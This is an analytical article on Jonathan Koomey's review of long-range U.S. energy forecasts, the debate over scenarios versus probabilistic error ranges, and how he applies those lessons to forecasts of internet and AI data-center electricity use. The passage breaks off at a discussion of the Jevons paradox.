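# Jonathan Koomey on the record of long-term energy forecasts, the case for scenarios, and AI electricity demand

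## How forecasts of American energy use in 2000 turned out

Jonathan Koomey is an American energy analyst who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s. In 2002 he and two co-authors, Paul Craig and Ashok Gadgil, compared several decades of forecasts of U.S. energy use in 2000 with actual use that year. At the time, Koomey led a forecasting group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Gadgil worked there too, and Craig was a retired engineering professor at the University of California, Davis, according to Berkeley Lab. Most of the forecasts were far too high, and the forecasters had been far too confident in them. Koomey has since applied that lesson to predictions of data centers' electricity needs, first for the internet and now for artificial intelligence.

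A point forecast is a single number for the expected value of something at a future date. A scenario describes one possible future in detail. Analysts build several scenarios and use them to compare choices, without claiming that any one of them will happen. The forecasts in the 2002 paper mostly concern primary energy, which is energy counted as it enters the economy, so it includes the large amount of energy lost when a power station turns coal into electricity. The unit here is the exajoule (EJ), a billion billion joules. American sources usually use quads (quadrillions of British thermal units), and one quad is 1.055 EJ.

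Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, considered only U.S. forecasts that extended at least two decades ahead. Forecasters in the 1970s routinely ended their projections in 2000 because it is a round number. Many of the forecasts come from a 1979 Department of Energy review, which summarized dozens of them on one graph. When Craig and colleagues added actual energy use to that graph, it fell at the very bottom of the range.

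They put actual use at 103 EJ in their text and at 105 EJ in the caption to the graph. Official statistics don't resolve the difference. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy data, gave 99.0 quads, or 104 EJ, for 2000 in its *Annual Energy Review 2007*. Its *Monthly Energy Review June 2026* gives 102 EJ, mainly because the agency now counts renewable energy at a lower value. This 3 EJ spread is small compared with the forecast errors of 40 to 100 EJ.

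### The size of the misses

The government's own forecast had the largest error among the paper's main examples. The Interior Department published a forecast by Walter Dupree and J. A. West in 1972, the last official one before the 1973 oil embargo, and Dupree revised it in 1975. The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson produced theirs in 1979 with an econometric model, which uses past data to estimate the relations between prices, incomes and energy use. Resources for the Future, a research institute, published a survey of American resource needs in 1963.

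| Forecast | Published | Expected use in 2000 | Excess over 103 EJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Department (Dupree and West) | 1972 | 201 EJ | 95% |
| Interior Department, revised | 1975 | 172 EJ | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 EJ | 63% |
| Resources for the Future (medium projection) | 1963 | 141 EJ | 37% |

Dupree and West based their forecast on an expected growth rate of 3.6% a year, about the same as in the previous two decades. In 1971, the last full year before they published, the country used 73 EJ of energy, according to EIA. Growing at 3.6% a year for 29 years would multiply that by about 2.8, to a little over 200 EJ. Actual use grew by a factor of 1.4, or about 1.2% a year. Compounded over 29 years, the difference of 2.4 percentage points a year made the forecast nearly twice actual use.

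Dupree and West's forecast was already too high by 1980. They expected the United States to use 101 EJ in 1980 and 123 EJ in 1985, but it used 82 EJ and 81 EJ. Their forecasts for those years appear in Lane (1977), *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Dupree and West's figure for 2000 was typical of early-1970s forecasts that assumed historical growth would continue. Lane averaged those forecasts and got 192 quads, almost exactly the same.

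Chauncey Starr, an engineer and prominent advocate of nuclear power, projected the share of primary energy that would be used to generate electricity. That share had grown by 2.6% a year for decades, and he extended the trend to reach 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. The trend could not have continued long after 2000, because a 50% share growing at 2.6% a year would reach 100% in 27 years. Craig and colleagues point out that Starr never considered where the limit might be and that his analysis included no economics. In their account, expectations like his, combined with optimistic estimates of nuclear costs, led to massive overestimates of the need for power plants, especially nuclear ones.

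### Why energy use left the trend

In October 1973 Arab oil ministers cut off exports to the United States and other countries that supported Israel in the war then under way. *Room for Improvement*, a 2002 paper by Laitner, DeCanio, Koomey and colleagues, reports that the price of oil rose from $3 or $4 a barrel to between $12 and $15. A second shock followed in 1979. Before the embargo, American energy use had risen in step with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, and forecasters had treated the relation as fixed. The shocks pushed firms, households and governments to use energy more efficiently, and the relation broke. This was a structural change, meaning a break in a relation that held in the past. The country used 80 EJ in 1973 and 77 EJ in 1983, according to EIA, whereas growth of 3.6% a year would have raised energy use by more than 40%.

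Slower economic growth, as well as better efficiency, made the forecasts too high. Starr had forecast total energy use from its relation to gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, and assumed that the economy would keep growing at its postwar pace. Growth slowed, and the relation did not hold. Craig and colleagues do not separate how much of the overshoot came from better efficiency and how much from an economy smaller than forecasters had expected.

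Forecasts made after the embargo were also too high. Dupree (1975) noted in *United States Energy Through The Year 2000 (Revised)* that problems with domestic supply had been evident even in 1972, when oil production was already past its peak. His revised forecast allowed for higher prices and new government policies but was still 67% too high.

Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast is the most instructive because a wrong price for 2000 cannot explain its error. They assumed that oil would cost roughly $25 a barrel that year and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Those prices were close to the actual averages, yet they overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Work by Alan Sanstad, Koomey and John Laitner, which Craig and colleagues cite, found that models of that generation give the correct consumption for 2000 only when given prices several times higher than the actual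 ones. On this reading, the modelers had the prices right but the response to them wrong, because their equations left out technical change that arises within the economy itself. However, their prices for the years before 2000 may have been wrong, and an early price spike can leave behind efficient cars and buildings that keep saving energy after prices fall.

Models from the early 1980s erred in the opposite way. Laitner and colleagues describe five studies that came within about 5% of actual consumption in 2000 but overestimated energy prices, for some fuels by several hundred percent. The economy saved as much energy as the modelers expected, but at far lower prices than they had thought necessary.

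The 1963 study by Resources for the Future was about right for 1980, but only because two errors cancelled. Energy use grew faster than the study projected in the 1960s and much more slowly after the embargo. After 1980 only the second error kept growing, so the study's forecast for 2000 was 37% too high. Hans Landsberg, its lead author, looked back two decades later and concluded that a forecaster "is a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

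Some forecasters did expect the slowdown. The California Energy Commission studied what people used electricity for instead of just extending past trends. In the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley already had an air conditioner, so the commission reasoned that air conditioning would add little more demand, and it correctly expected electricity growth in the state to slow.

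### The low path that came close

In his 1976 *Foreign Affairs* article *Energy Strategy*, Amory Lovins described two paths that the United States might follow over the next 50 years. The "hard" path continued federal policy, with a rapid build-up of large central plants, especially for electricity. On the "soft" path, the country would commit itself to efficiency and renewable energy, and its total energy use in 2000 would be about 100 EJ. According to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, that was 4% below the actual figure, while the best econometric forecasts of the time were 60 to 70% too high. Trellis also stresses that Lovins was arguing that the country could and should take the soft path, not forecasting that it would, which makes the path a scenario.

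Sources disagree about how much credit Lovins deserves for the match. MasterResource, a free-market blog critical of him, attributes it to "a lost decade of demand growth". Trellis finds that his path was even closer, 0.8% below actual use, after correcting for how much the economy grew. But he got the direction wrong, since energy use on the soft path was already falling by 2000, whereas actual use had grown by 1.7% a year through the 1990s. MasterResource gives Lovins's figure for 2025 as 75 quads (79 EJ), while EIA puts actual use at 102 EJ. That is slightly less than in 2000, so the growth that most forecasters assumed did not resume over the next 25 years either.

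Lovins was far off on the fuel mix. His path for 2000 had no nuclear power and drew 26% of its energy from renewables. Calculations from EIA's table show that nuclear power actually supplied 8%, renewables 6%, oil and gas 63%, and coal 23%. Craig and colleagues give incorrect shares. Their figures for actual use add up to 114% because they put nuclear power at 22%, and their figures for Lovins's path add up to only 75%. If the other entries for the path are right, its oil and gas share should be 51%, not the printed 26%.

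He was not the only one to come close on the total. The Institute for Energy Analysis, a research group under the physicist Alvin Weinberg, expected much slower growth than most, and its low case of 107 EJ was only 2% too high. A "zero energy growth" scenario from the Ford Foundation put the total at 100 quads, or about 106 EJ. Lane left that scenario out when averaging the forecasts that assumed conservation. With dozens of projections spread between roughly 100 and 200 EJ, a few were likely to be close, so accuracy on the total is by itself only modest evidence of foresight.

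Experts' opinions of Lovins at the time depended heavily on their own outlook. For a 1983 book, Martin Greenberger and colleagues surveyed close to 200 experts and divided them into two camps. "Traditionalists" favored growth and nuclear power and trusted markets, while "reformists" put the environment and conservation first and preferred renewables. Each expert graded the energy studies of the 1970s from A to E. Traditionalists gave Lovins an E for analytical quality and reformists gave him an A-minus, though both camps gave him an A for the attention he attracted. The Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project, another early argument for conservation, received a D from traditionalists and an A-minus from reformists. One study, by the Ford Foundation and Resources for the Future, earned an A for quality from both camps, but its grades for influence were D and C.

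### How far the evidence reaches

In their narrative review, Craig and colleagues picked examples to illustrate forecasting methods and did not score every forecast by one rule, so the table above can't be read as an average. They say they chose Hudson and Jorgenson for their prominence and could have used many others. Laitner and colleagues reprint a broader list of 14 projections for 2000, made from 1974 to 1977. All were too high, by 43% on average, which supports Craig and colleagues on the direction of the error but suggests it was smaller. Joskow (2003), an economist, thought better of two large studies from 1979. He wrote in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* that they had "stood the test of time very well", though he was weighing their policy advice as well as their numbers.

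Some energy forecasts have also been too low. Forecasters in the 1960s typically expected the country to use about 63 EJ in 1970, and it used 72. Forecasters have been overconfident more consistently than they have erred in one direction. Laitner and colleagues describe a test of EIA's mid-1980s outlooks, which gave high and low values for about 180 quantities in 1990. About 70% of the outcomes fell outside the published ranges.

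*The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003), the most systematic scoring, covers a later and calmer period. It compares the main projection in each of EIA's annual outlooks from 1982 onward with actual energy use. The average error was about 2% for projections less than ten years ahead and about 4% at ten to thirteen years, and the projections tended to be too low. These errors are much smaller than those of the 1970s forecasts, but much of the accuracy came from errors that offset each other. Total energy use is GDP multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. At ten years or more, EIA's figures for GDP were over 15% too high and those for intensity over 15% too low. Errors of exactly 15% would leave the total only 2% too low, since 1.15 times 0.85 is 0.98. Correcting only one of the two errors would have made EIA's forecasts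 of energy use worse.

O'Neill and Desai found no clear improvement in EIA's forecasts between 1982 and the early 2000s, even though EIA introduced a more detailed model with its 1994 outlook. They also warned that the small errors they found came from years without a crisis like those of the 1970s, and that another disruption could make the errors larger. Their reliable results stop at thirteen years, while Craig and colleagues studied forecasts of two decades or more, so small errors at ten years do not contradict large ones at twenty-five.

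*Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, EIA's own review by Sanchez, found that every outlook from 1991 to 2002 underestimated future electricity sales, by less than 3% on average. Sanchez listed the spread of computers and the growth of the internet among the possible reasons.

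## Why Koomey prefers scenarios to a single forecast

Craig and colleagues blamed the bad forecasts only partly on poor models. They argued that no method can reliably forecast a country's energy use decades ahead, because people keep inventing technologies and changing how they live and work.

### What makes a system predictable

The argument starts from a 1992 report by Hodges and Dewar of RAND, an American research institute. They call a model "validatable" if its predictions can earn high confidence, and they set four conditions for the situation it describes:

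1. People can observe it.
2. Its structure stays the same over time.
3. Its structure stays the same when conditions outside the model change.
4. People can collect ample and accurate data on it.

A satellite's orbit meets all four conditions. Observers can measure the satellite's position as often as they need to. Gravity will work next year as it does today, and a recession or an election won't change it. Engineers can therefore calculate orbits precisely enough to run the Global Positioning System.

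Long-range energy forecasts fail because the structure of energy use changes, as it did when the link between energy use and economic output broke after 1973. Conditions outside a model can matter just as much, as in California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001. The state's forecasts of peak electricity demand had generally been within 5% of the actual figure, and usually a little high, but the power still went out. Almost no one had expected the combination of causes: a dry winter in the Northwest had cut the hydropower available to California, neighboring states were using more of their own electricity, many power plants shut down at the same time, and loopholes in the new market rules let suppliers manipulate the market.

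A model that fails Hodges and Dewar's conditions can still be useful, but they expect it to be imprecise, with errors that no one can quantify. Koomey's critics dispute that the errors can't be quantified.

Craig and colleagues also distinguish what is likely to happen if current trends continue from what is possible if society makes different choices. Trend lines and econometric models can help estimate what is likely, mainly over periods too short for the structure to change much. Scenarios are better for exploring what is possible, such as how much energy the country would use under strict efficiency standards.

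A forecast that turns out wrong can still succeed if it warns people of a problem and they prevent it. In California, the analysis that led the state's energy commission to expect slower growth in electricity use also contributed to state and later federal efficiency laws. Those laws reduced demand further, and utilities canceled orders for many power plants. This is a reasonable way to judge a warning, but it could excuse almost any failed forecast of trouble unless there is evidence that people acted on the warning.

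### Scenarios and the Shell case

Herman Kahn, an American strategist, introduced scenarios to forecasting and took the term from Hollywood, where writers work out a film's story line on boards. A team can add figures for energy use, population or prices to its stories. Craig and colleagues think the best scenarios draw attention to possible structural changes, and the weakest assume without much thought that today's driving forces will continue. *Seven Tomorrows*, a 1982 book of scenarios, includes an implausible one because something that could not plausibly be foreseen might upset all the reasonable ones. In it, a preacher from the American West converts the nation to low-impact living.

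The paper's main success story is Royal Dutch Shell. In the 1960s a group there led by Pierre Wack pictured the company floating down a "river of oil". Smooth water stood for steady growth in production, and rapids and waterfalls stood for technical, economic or political trouble. The most important danger the group identified was the growing market power of a few oil-producing countries, especially Saudi Arabia. According to Craig and colleagues, the exercise made Shell's managers alert to surprises and helped the company respond more readily to the 1973 embargo.

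The evidence for that is thin. Craig and colleagues rely on two articles that Wack himself published in 1985, twelve years after the embargo, and they don't name any decision that Shell made differently. Stories told afterwards also tend to flatter the forecaster, because people who know the outcome remember their forecasts as better than they were. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses this "hindsight bias". A proper test would compare many companies that used scenarios with many that didn't, and would include those whose scenarios missed what was coming. The Shell case does show that people could recognize an oil shock as possible years ahead, even though no one could know whether or when it would happen.

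### Simple models and plans that survive a bad forecast

Craig and colleagues want forecasters to begin by asking who will make the decision, when, and what the options are. Forecasters should then write several well-considered scenarios and compare them with projections from groups with different methods and sponsors. They should document every assumption so that any competent analyst could recreate the work.

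Most of all, planners should look for strategies that depend less on the forecast. The paper gives the example of computer companies that began assembling machines only after customers ordered them, so they had less need to guess how many they would sell.

The preference for simple models comes partly from an episode at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria. The institute had spent several years and millions of dollars on a study of the world's future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, took some of the study's key input assumptions and reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator. The elaborate modeling had added almost nothing to the assumptions. Keepin concluded that the projections were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis".

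Keepin's calculation lets readers see which assumptions produce the answer and argue about them. It does not show that simple models are more accurate, since a calculator fed with bad assumptions gives the same bad answer. Craig and colleagues cite a study by William Huss of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, in which econometric methods were no more accurate than extending trends and using judgment. Complexity alone is no reason to trust a model, though a question with many interacting parts may still require a complex one.

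### The argument in Koomey's later work

Koomey has repeated and extended the argument for more than twenty years. In *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003), Koomey, Craig and colleagues complained that forecasters rarely review their own past work, even though doing so could show why it succeeded or failed. They cited Landsberg's review of his 1963 projections as an example to follow and urged the people who use forecasts to support more such reviews.

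In a 2011 article, Koomey and Irene Scher asked whether anyone can accurately forecast economic systems, using soybean oil as a case study. EIA had projected the price of soybean biodiesel by assuming a simple relation between demand for soybean oil and its price. That relation explained little of the price swings that followed. Scher and Koomey thought changes in the market's structure and new trading behavior explained them better. One commodity is not enough to answer their question for economic systems in general, but the forecast failed as one would expect from their argument.

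Koomey also presented these ideas to federal energy and environmental staff in 2016. By then he had reduced the conditions for accuracy to two. He wrote in *My webinar for DOE + EPA today* (2016) that predictions can be accurate when a system has a consistent structure and there are no surprises, and that virtually no economic system meets either condition.

He applied this reasoning to climate policy in *Moving beyond benefit-cost analysis of climate change* (2013), where he argued that no one can really calculate benefits and costs decades ahead. In 2023 he and three co-authors went further in a commentary, *Abandon the idea of an "optimal economic path" for climate policy*, which criticized the approach of William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change. Nordhaus uses models to find the point at which cutting one more ton of carbon dioxide would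 cost as much as the damage it avoids. He takes that point as the best level of emission cuts and uses it to set the right carbon price.

Koomey says this approach assumes that a single best path exists, that it doesn't depend on human choices, and that analysts can discover it in advance. He rejects all three assumptions because technologies often become cheaper as people make and use more of them. Building solar panels early, for example, lowers the price of later panels and so changes which path is cheapest. Small early differences can grow into large ones, and a model can't reliably trace them decades ahead. This is a good argument against treating one calculated path as correct, but it doesn't help a government that wants a carbon price and still has to choose a number.

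### The case for probabilities

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, thinks scenarios often increase the overconfidence they are meant to reduce. He developed the objection with David Keith in a 2008 paper and summarized it in a later talk, *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. People judge how probable something is partly by how easily they can imagine it. Detail makes a scenario easier to imagine, so it feels more probable, even though each new detail makes it less probable because one more thing has to come true. A vivid story also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome.

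Laboratory studies give some support to a general concern about overconfidence. People gave ranges that they thought had only a 2% chance of missing the true value, but the ranges missed it 5% to 50% of the time, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making. The questions were about known facts, such as the length of the Panama Canal, and the studies did not test scenarios.

Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, points to a related weakness. Scenario writers ask for "plausible" futures so that people will think beyond the probable ones. If people take "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable", the exercise won't broaden their thinking.

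Morgan also complains that planners need probabilities, which scenarios usually lack. He quotes the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who urged the scientists who wrote a United Nations panel's emissions scenarios to say how likely each one was. They declined. Schneider warned that users would have to work out the implied probabilities themselves, often with less expertise than the scientists had. Craig and colleagues, by contrast, had praised the panel's wide range of scenarios as a sign of better method.

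Strictly speaking, a scenario that gives an exact figure for every year has a probability of zero, because it is one of infinitely many possible paths. Morgan accepts this but points out that analysts can estimate the probability of a range, such as the chance that electricity use in 2050 will fall between two values. He also suggests listing every development that could make a quantity very high and every one that could make it very low, then having critics challenge the lists repeatedly. This gives planners outer limits without requiring them to believe in any one scenario.

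In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) used the errors in past forecasts to calculate ranges for new ones. Suppose the errors in past five-year forecasts of electricity sales had a standard deviation of 6%. A new forecast of 4,000 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) would then have a range of about 3,760 to 4,240. If the errors follow a bell curve, the actual figure should fall inside that range about two-thirds of the time.

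They tested several versions of the method on 18 quantities in EIA's annual outlooks, including fuel prices, coal production and electricity sales. They measured past errors using data up to 2002, then checked the resulting ranges against outlooks from 2003 to 2014. They gave better scores to ranges that were narrow and assigned high probability to values near the actual one. A bell curve centered on EIA's main forecast ranked first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities, and it scored better than EIA's scenarios for almost all of them. On average, the band between EIA's highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of actual values.

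That is strong evidence against treating EIA's high and low cases as the limits of what is likely. It also counts against Hodges and Dewar's claim that no one can quantify the errors of such models, at least over the two to nine years that Kaack and colleagues used for their rankings. It is less relevant to scenarios like Shell's, because EIA made its cases by changing a few inputs to its main forecast, whereas Craig and colleagues want scenarios that include breaks with the past.

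*Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, a 2026 study by Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues, calculated probabilities differently, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. The study estimated that data centers in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas had an electricity demand of 4.3 gigawatts (GW), or 4.3 billion watts, in 2025. Each of the simulation's 100,000 runs used growth rates drawn at random from 15 forecasts by consultants, banks and research bodies. The middle 75% of runs gave a demand of 6.7 to 11 GW in 2031. The study put the utilities' own forecasts at 14.3 GW in total, and only 218 runs, or about 0.22%, went higher.

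### When the past is a poor guide

The 0.22% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Judging by the growth rates and yearly results in the study, only one combination exceeds 14.3 GW. It pairs the highest early rate, 27% a year for four years, with the highest later rate, 13.5% a year for two years, and reaches 14.4 GW. The figure therefore reflects how rarely the model combines the two highest rates. It can be the real probability only if the 15 forecasts cover the real possibilities in the right proportions.

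The starting point also matters a great deal. Manickaraj and colleagues acknowledge that utility filings may put the 2025 load at 5.1 to 6.7 GW. Starting from 6.7 GW, the same growth rates would give a middle range of about 10.4 to 17.1 GW in 2031. The 10 GW of growth that the utilities expect would bring the total to 16.7 GW, within that range.

The energy forecasts of the 1970s show the danger of sampling from other people's predictions. A simulation that drew at random from the forecasts in the Department of Energy's 1979 review would have assigned almost no probability to actual energy use in 2000. Forecasters working at the same time often share assumptions, so their agreement can be weak evidence that they are right. The Southeast study is still a useful challenge to the utilities, because it shows that they expect faster growth than nearly all the outside forecasts imply.

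Ranges built from past errors avoid this problem, since they depend on what happened. But they assume that future errors will resemble past ones. According to *Improving Prediction of Energy Futures* in Issues in Science and Technology, models in the 1960s tended to underestimate energy growth and those of the 1970s tended to overestimate it. An analyst in 1972 with only the 1960s errors to go on would probably have drawn a range far too narrow to cover the errors that followed.

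Kaack and colleagues concede that both forecasting and the energy system can change, so no one can be sure their results will hold in the future. They recommend using error ranges and scenarios together. They also found that correcting EIA's forecasts for their past bias made most of them worse, which shows how unstable the record is.

For forecasts up to about ten years ahead, Kaack and colleagues have the better evidence. Their error ranges passed a test on data they had not used to build them, while the case for scenarios has no comparable test and still rests mainly on stories like Shell's. The ranges also depend on the kind of record that Koomey wanted forecasters to keep when he called for more retrospectives in 2003. Over several decades, Koomey's objection is much stronger, because few forecasts of that length have reached their target dates and the structure has more time to change.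 But scenario writers can't foresee those changes any better than forecasters can, and a planner with limited money still has to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. Craig and colleagues themselves write that forecasters can usually do no better than bracket what they think is likely, which is already a rough judgment of probability.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Craig and colleagues recommend statistical analysis of uncertainty where appropriate. In another talk, *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan cites their 2002 paper and recommends simpler models for longer-range forecasts. He would add error ranges to official forecasts that run up to a few decades. For longer periods, he suggests starting with the decision and asking whether a different prediction would change it. If it would, and no one can predict precisely enough,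 he advises looking for a choice that works across many futures or one that planners can make in stages.

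## How Koomey applied the lesson to the internet and then to AI

Three years before the 2002 paper, Koomey was disputing a forecast about computers. In May 1999, *Forbes* magazine published an article by Peter Huber, one of its columnists, and Mark Mills, an energy consultant. They claimed that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 8% of American electricity, and that all computers and related equipment used 13%. They thought the digital economy would use half within a decade. The figures came from a report that Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry group. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) reprints the article and the emails that followed.

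### The 13% claim

The Environmental Protection Agency asked Koomey's group at Berkeley Lab to look at Mills's report. In a preliminary reply, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, went through the internet total item by item and cut it by a factor of about eight. Five items made up more than 80% of Mills's total:

| Electricity for the internet, about 1998 | Mills | Berkeley Lab |
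|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh |
| Web servers | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh |
| Office computers | 44 TWh | 7.2 TWh |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh |
| Home computers | 31 TWh | 5 TWh |

Mills assumed that a typical mainframe drew 250 kilowatts day and night, half for the computer and half for cooling. Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew only slightly more than that before cooling. Koomey and colleagues started with a current IBM mainframe, which drew 3.2 kilowatts, quadrupled that to allow for attached equipment, and added half again for cooling, for a total of 19.2 kilowatts. Mills estimated the number of web servers by counting websites, though one server can host dozens of them. He also assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when measurements pointed to less than 200.

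In a fuller count, Koomey (2000) reported in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity, including the electricity needed to manufacture it.

Mills defended his method before Congress that year by comparing it to estimating the crowd in a stadium from the number of hot dogs and soft drinks, which he said should give roughly the right answer. Koomey replied that it would only if the assumptions were accurate. National statistics didn't fit Mills's account either. Electricity sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year since, as internet use was taking off. Mills's best support was an EIA survey that, by his account, put computers in commercial buildings at 4% of national electricity use in 1995. That is higher than Koomey's 3% but far below 13%.

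The false starting point made the forecast look less extreme than it was. Computing's share would have to grow by about 14% a year to go from 13% to 50% in ten years, but by about 32% a year to get there from 3%. Koomey (2011) reported in *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010* that data centers used about 2% of American electricity that year. That figure leaves out computers in homes and offices, but they could not have raised the total to 50%.

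The forecasters of the 1970s knew how much energy the country was using but misjudged how much it would use later, whereas Mills was wrong about the present, which anyone could check with a power meter. Koomey could refute him without forecasting anything, so the refutation is no evidence that Koomey can predict the future better than other people.

### From doubling to almost no growth

Data centers did go on to use much more electricity. Their worldwide use grew by about 16% a year from 2000 to 2005, roughly doubling, and by about 9% a year over the next five years, according to *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

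Data centers' electricity use then almost stopped growing. It rose by only 6% from 2010 to 2018, while the amount of computing they did rose about sixfold. Koomey and four co-authors published the analysis in *Science*. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) links to their spreadsheet so that others can check the analysis.

Koomey explained the change in a 2025 interview on *Catalyst*, a Latitude Media podcast. The doubling alarmed the industry, which began to work seriously on efficiency. Chip designers changed the layout of their processors, and companies moved their computing from their own inefficient server rooms to "hyperscale" data centers, the very large sites run by firms such as Google and Amazon. Those sites use less electricity for cooling and leave fewer machines idle.

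He reads every projection as a statement about two quantities:

electricity use = service demand × electricity per unit of computing

Service demand, the amount of computing that users want done, grew sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while total electricity use rose by only 6%. Electricity per unit of computing must therefore have fallen to about 18% of its 2010 level (1.06 ÷ 6), as machines, software and cooling became more efficient. That is a fall of about 19% a year, which nearly offset the growth in service demand of about 25% a year.

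An invented example shows how much depends on the second factor. American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a Berkeley Lab study that Koomey co-wrote. Suppose demand for their services grows tenfold over the next five years. If electricity use per unit of service falls by 20% a year, data centers will use about 577 TWh in 2028, and if it falls by 35% a year, they will use about 204 TWh. It would have to fall by about 37% a year to keep total electricity use flat.

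Both rates have some precedent. Until 2000, the energy efficiency of computers at full output doubled about every 1.6 years, so electricity per computation fell by 35% a year. Since then, efficiency has doubled about every 2.6 years, a fall of 23% a year in electricity per computation. An analyst could defend either rate from history, but the slower one gives an answer almost three times as large. Service demand is just as uncertain. If it grew fourfold instead of tenfold, electricity use in the 20% case would be 231 TWh.

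The formula is true by definition, so forecasters can't use it to predict either value, but they have to state both to use it. Shayle Kann, who interviewed Koomey for Latitude Media, pointed out that companies have already made much of the move to hyperscale sites and can make it only once, which is one reason not to carry the 19% forward. Koomey answered that designers have many other options, including better algorithms, better software and chips built for a single task.

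He also told a story about Steven Chu, a former director of Berkeley Lab. When the supercomputing team asked for a machine that would need 40 megawatts, Chu told them the lab didn't have the power. The team redesigned it to use 16 or 18. Koomey expects power shortages to push AI companies toward similar redesigns.

### What he says about AI forecasts

Koomey made his case on AI in the 2025 Bipartisan Policy Center report, the podcast and a March 2026 guide for regulators written with GridLab, which advises on the power grid. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, paid for the 2025 report, and Koomey disclosed funding for other projects from Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. All of these companies have reason to want less public alarm about AI's electricity use, but they also have reason to want people to believe in rapid growth, which Koomey questions in the report.

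Koomey's central claim is that nobody can predict computing's electricity use more than a few years ahead. He and his colleagues call longer projections "no better than guesswork". Koomey told Latitude Media that planned data centers give analysts some idea of the next two or three years, but that anyone who claims to know the figure for 2035 is making it up. Even past use is uncertain, because companies keep their data private and publish late. In October 2024, the International Energy Agency could only estimate that the world's data centers had used between 240 and 340 TWh in 2022.

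Projections also disagree widely. Goldman Sachs expected data centers' global electricity use to grow by just under 15% a year from 2023 to 2030, while Brownridge Research, an investment research firm, expected 28%. At those rates, electricity use in 2030 would be about 2.7 and 5.6 times its 2023 level, respectively. Koomey and his colleagues doubt that growth as fast as that of 2000 to 2005 can last long now that the industry is much bigger. They concede that the comparison with history is only suggestive, and that demand for AI could be unprecedented if its benefits are as large as many people think.

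Koomey also objects to where forecasters get their growth rates. He said on the podcast that many simply adopt Nvidia's sales plans for AI systems. Even if Nvidia's sales match its plans, buyers may run the machines for fewer hours than expected or find ways to get more computing out of each one. Koomey did not name any forecasts that make this mistake. In *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*, an article on the clean energy news site *Canary Media*, St. John quotes him making a similar complaint about consulting firms that extend a recent growth rate into the future. He thinks they gain attention and clients by predicting fast growth.

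Part of this criticism also applies to Koomey's own work. The 2024 Berkeley Lab report starts from shipments and orders of AI chips, so it too depends on what manufacturers expect to sell. But it explains its assumptions well enough for others to reproduce the result. Koomey says the International Energy Agency's projections do not. The report also gives a range, 6.7% to 12% of American electricity in 2028, instead of a point forecast.

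When Kann pressed him, Koomey gave a rough forecast. He would not be surprised if data centers' share of American electricity doubled again, from about 5% to 10% in five years, but he thought it would probably level off after that. He calculated that this would add only about 1% a year to national demand over those five years, which he considered manageable. He was reluctant to predict the levelling off, which is the kind of long-range claim he tells others not to trust.

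In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet expand the list of factors beyond service demand and computing efficiency to include cooling and power equipment, shortages that slow construction, and government policy. They recommend a set of scenarios, including some that differ sharply from conventional wisdom, and say that even projections of modest growth deserve caution.

The GridLab guide is less even-handed on this point. Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*, says it advises regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth and to avoid the common tendency to overestimate the energy effects of information technology. Mills is a good example of that tendency. But EIA's outlooks of the 1990s slightly underestimated electricity sales, perhaps partly because of computers, so a regulator who assumes every high forecast is inflated could underestimate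 demand.

### Does cheaper computing mean more electricity?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that reportedly cost far less to develop than similar American ones. Investors briefly wondered whether AI would need as many power plants as expected. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded by citing the Jevons paradox. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. By the same argument, cheaper computing will attract so much new use of AI that total electricity use will rise.

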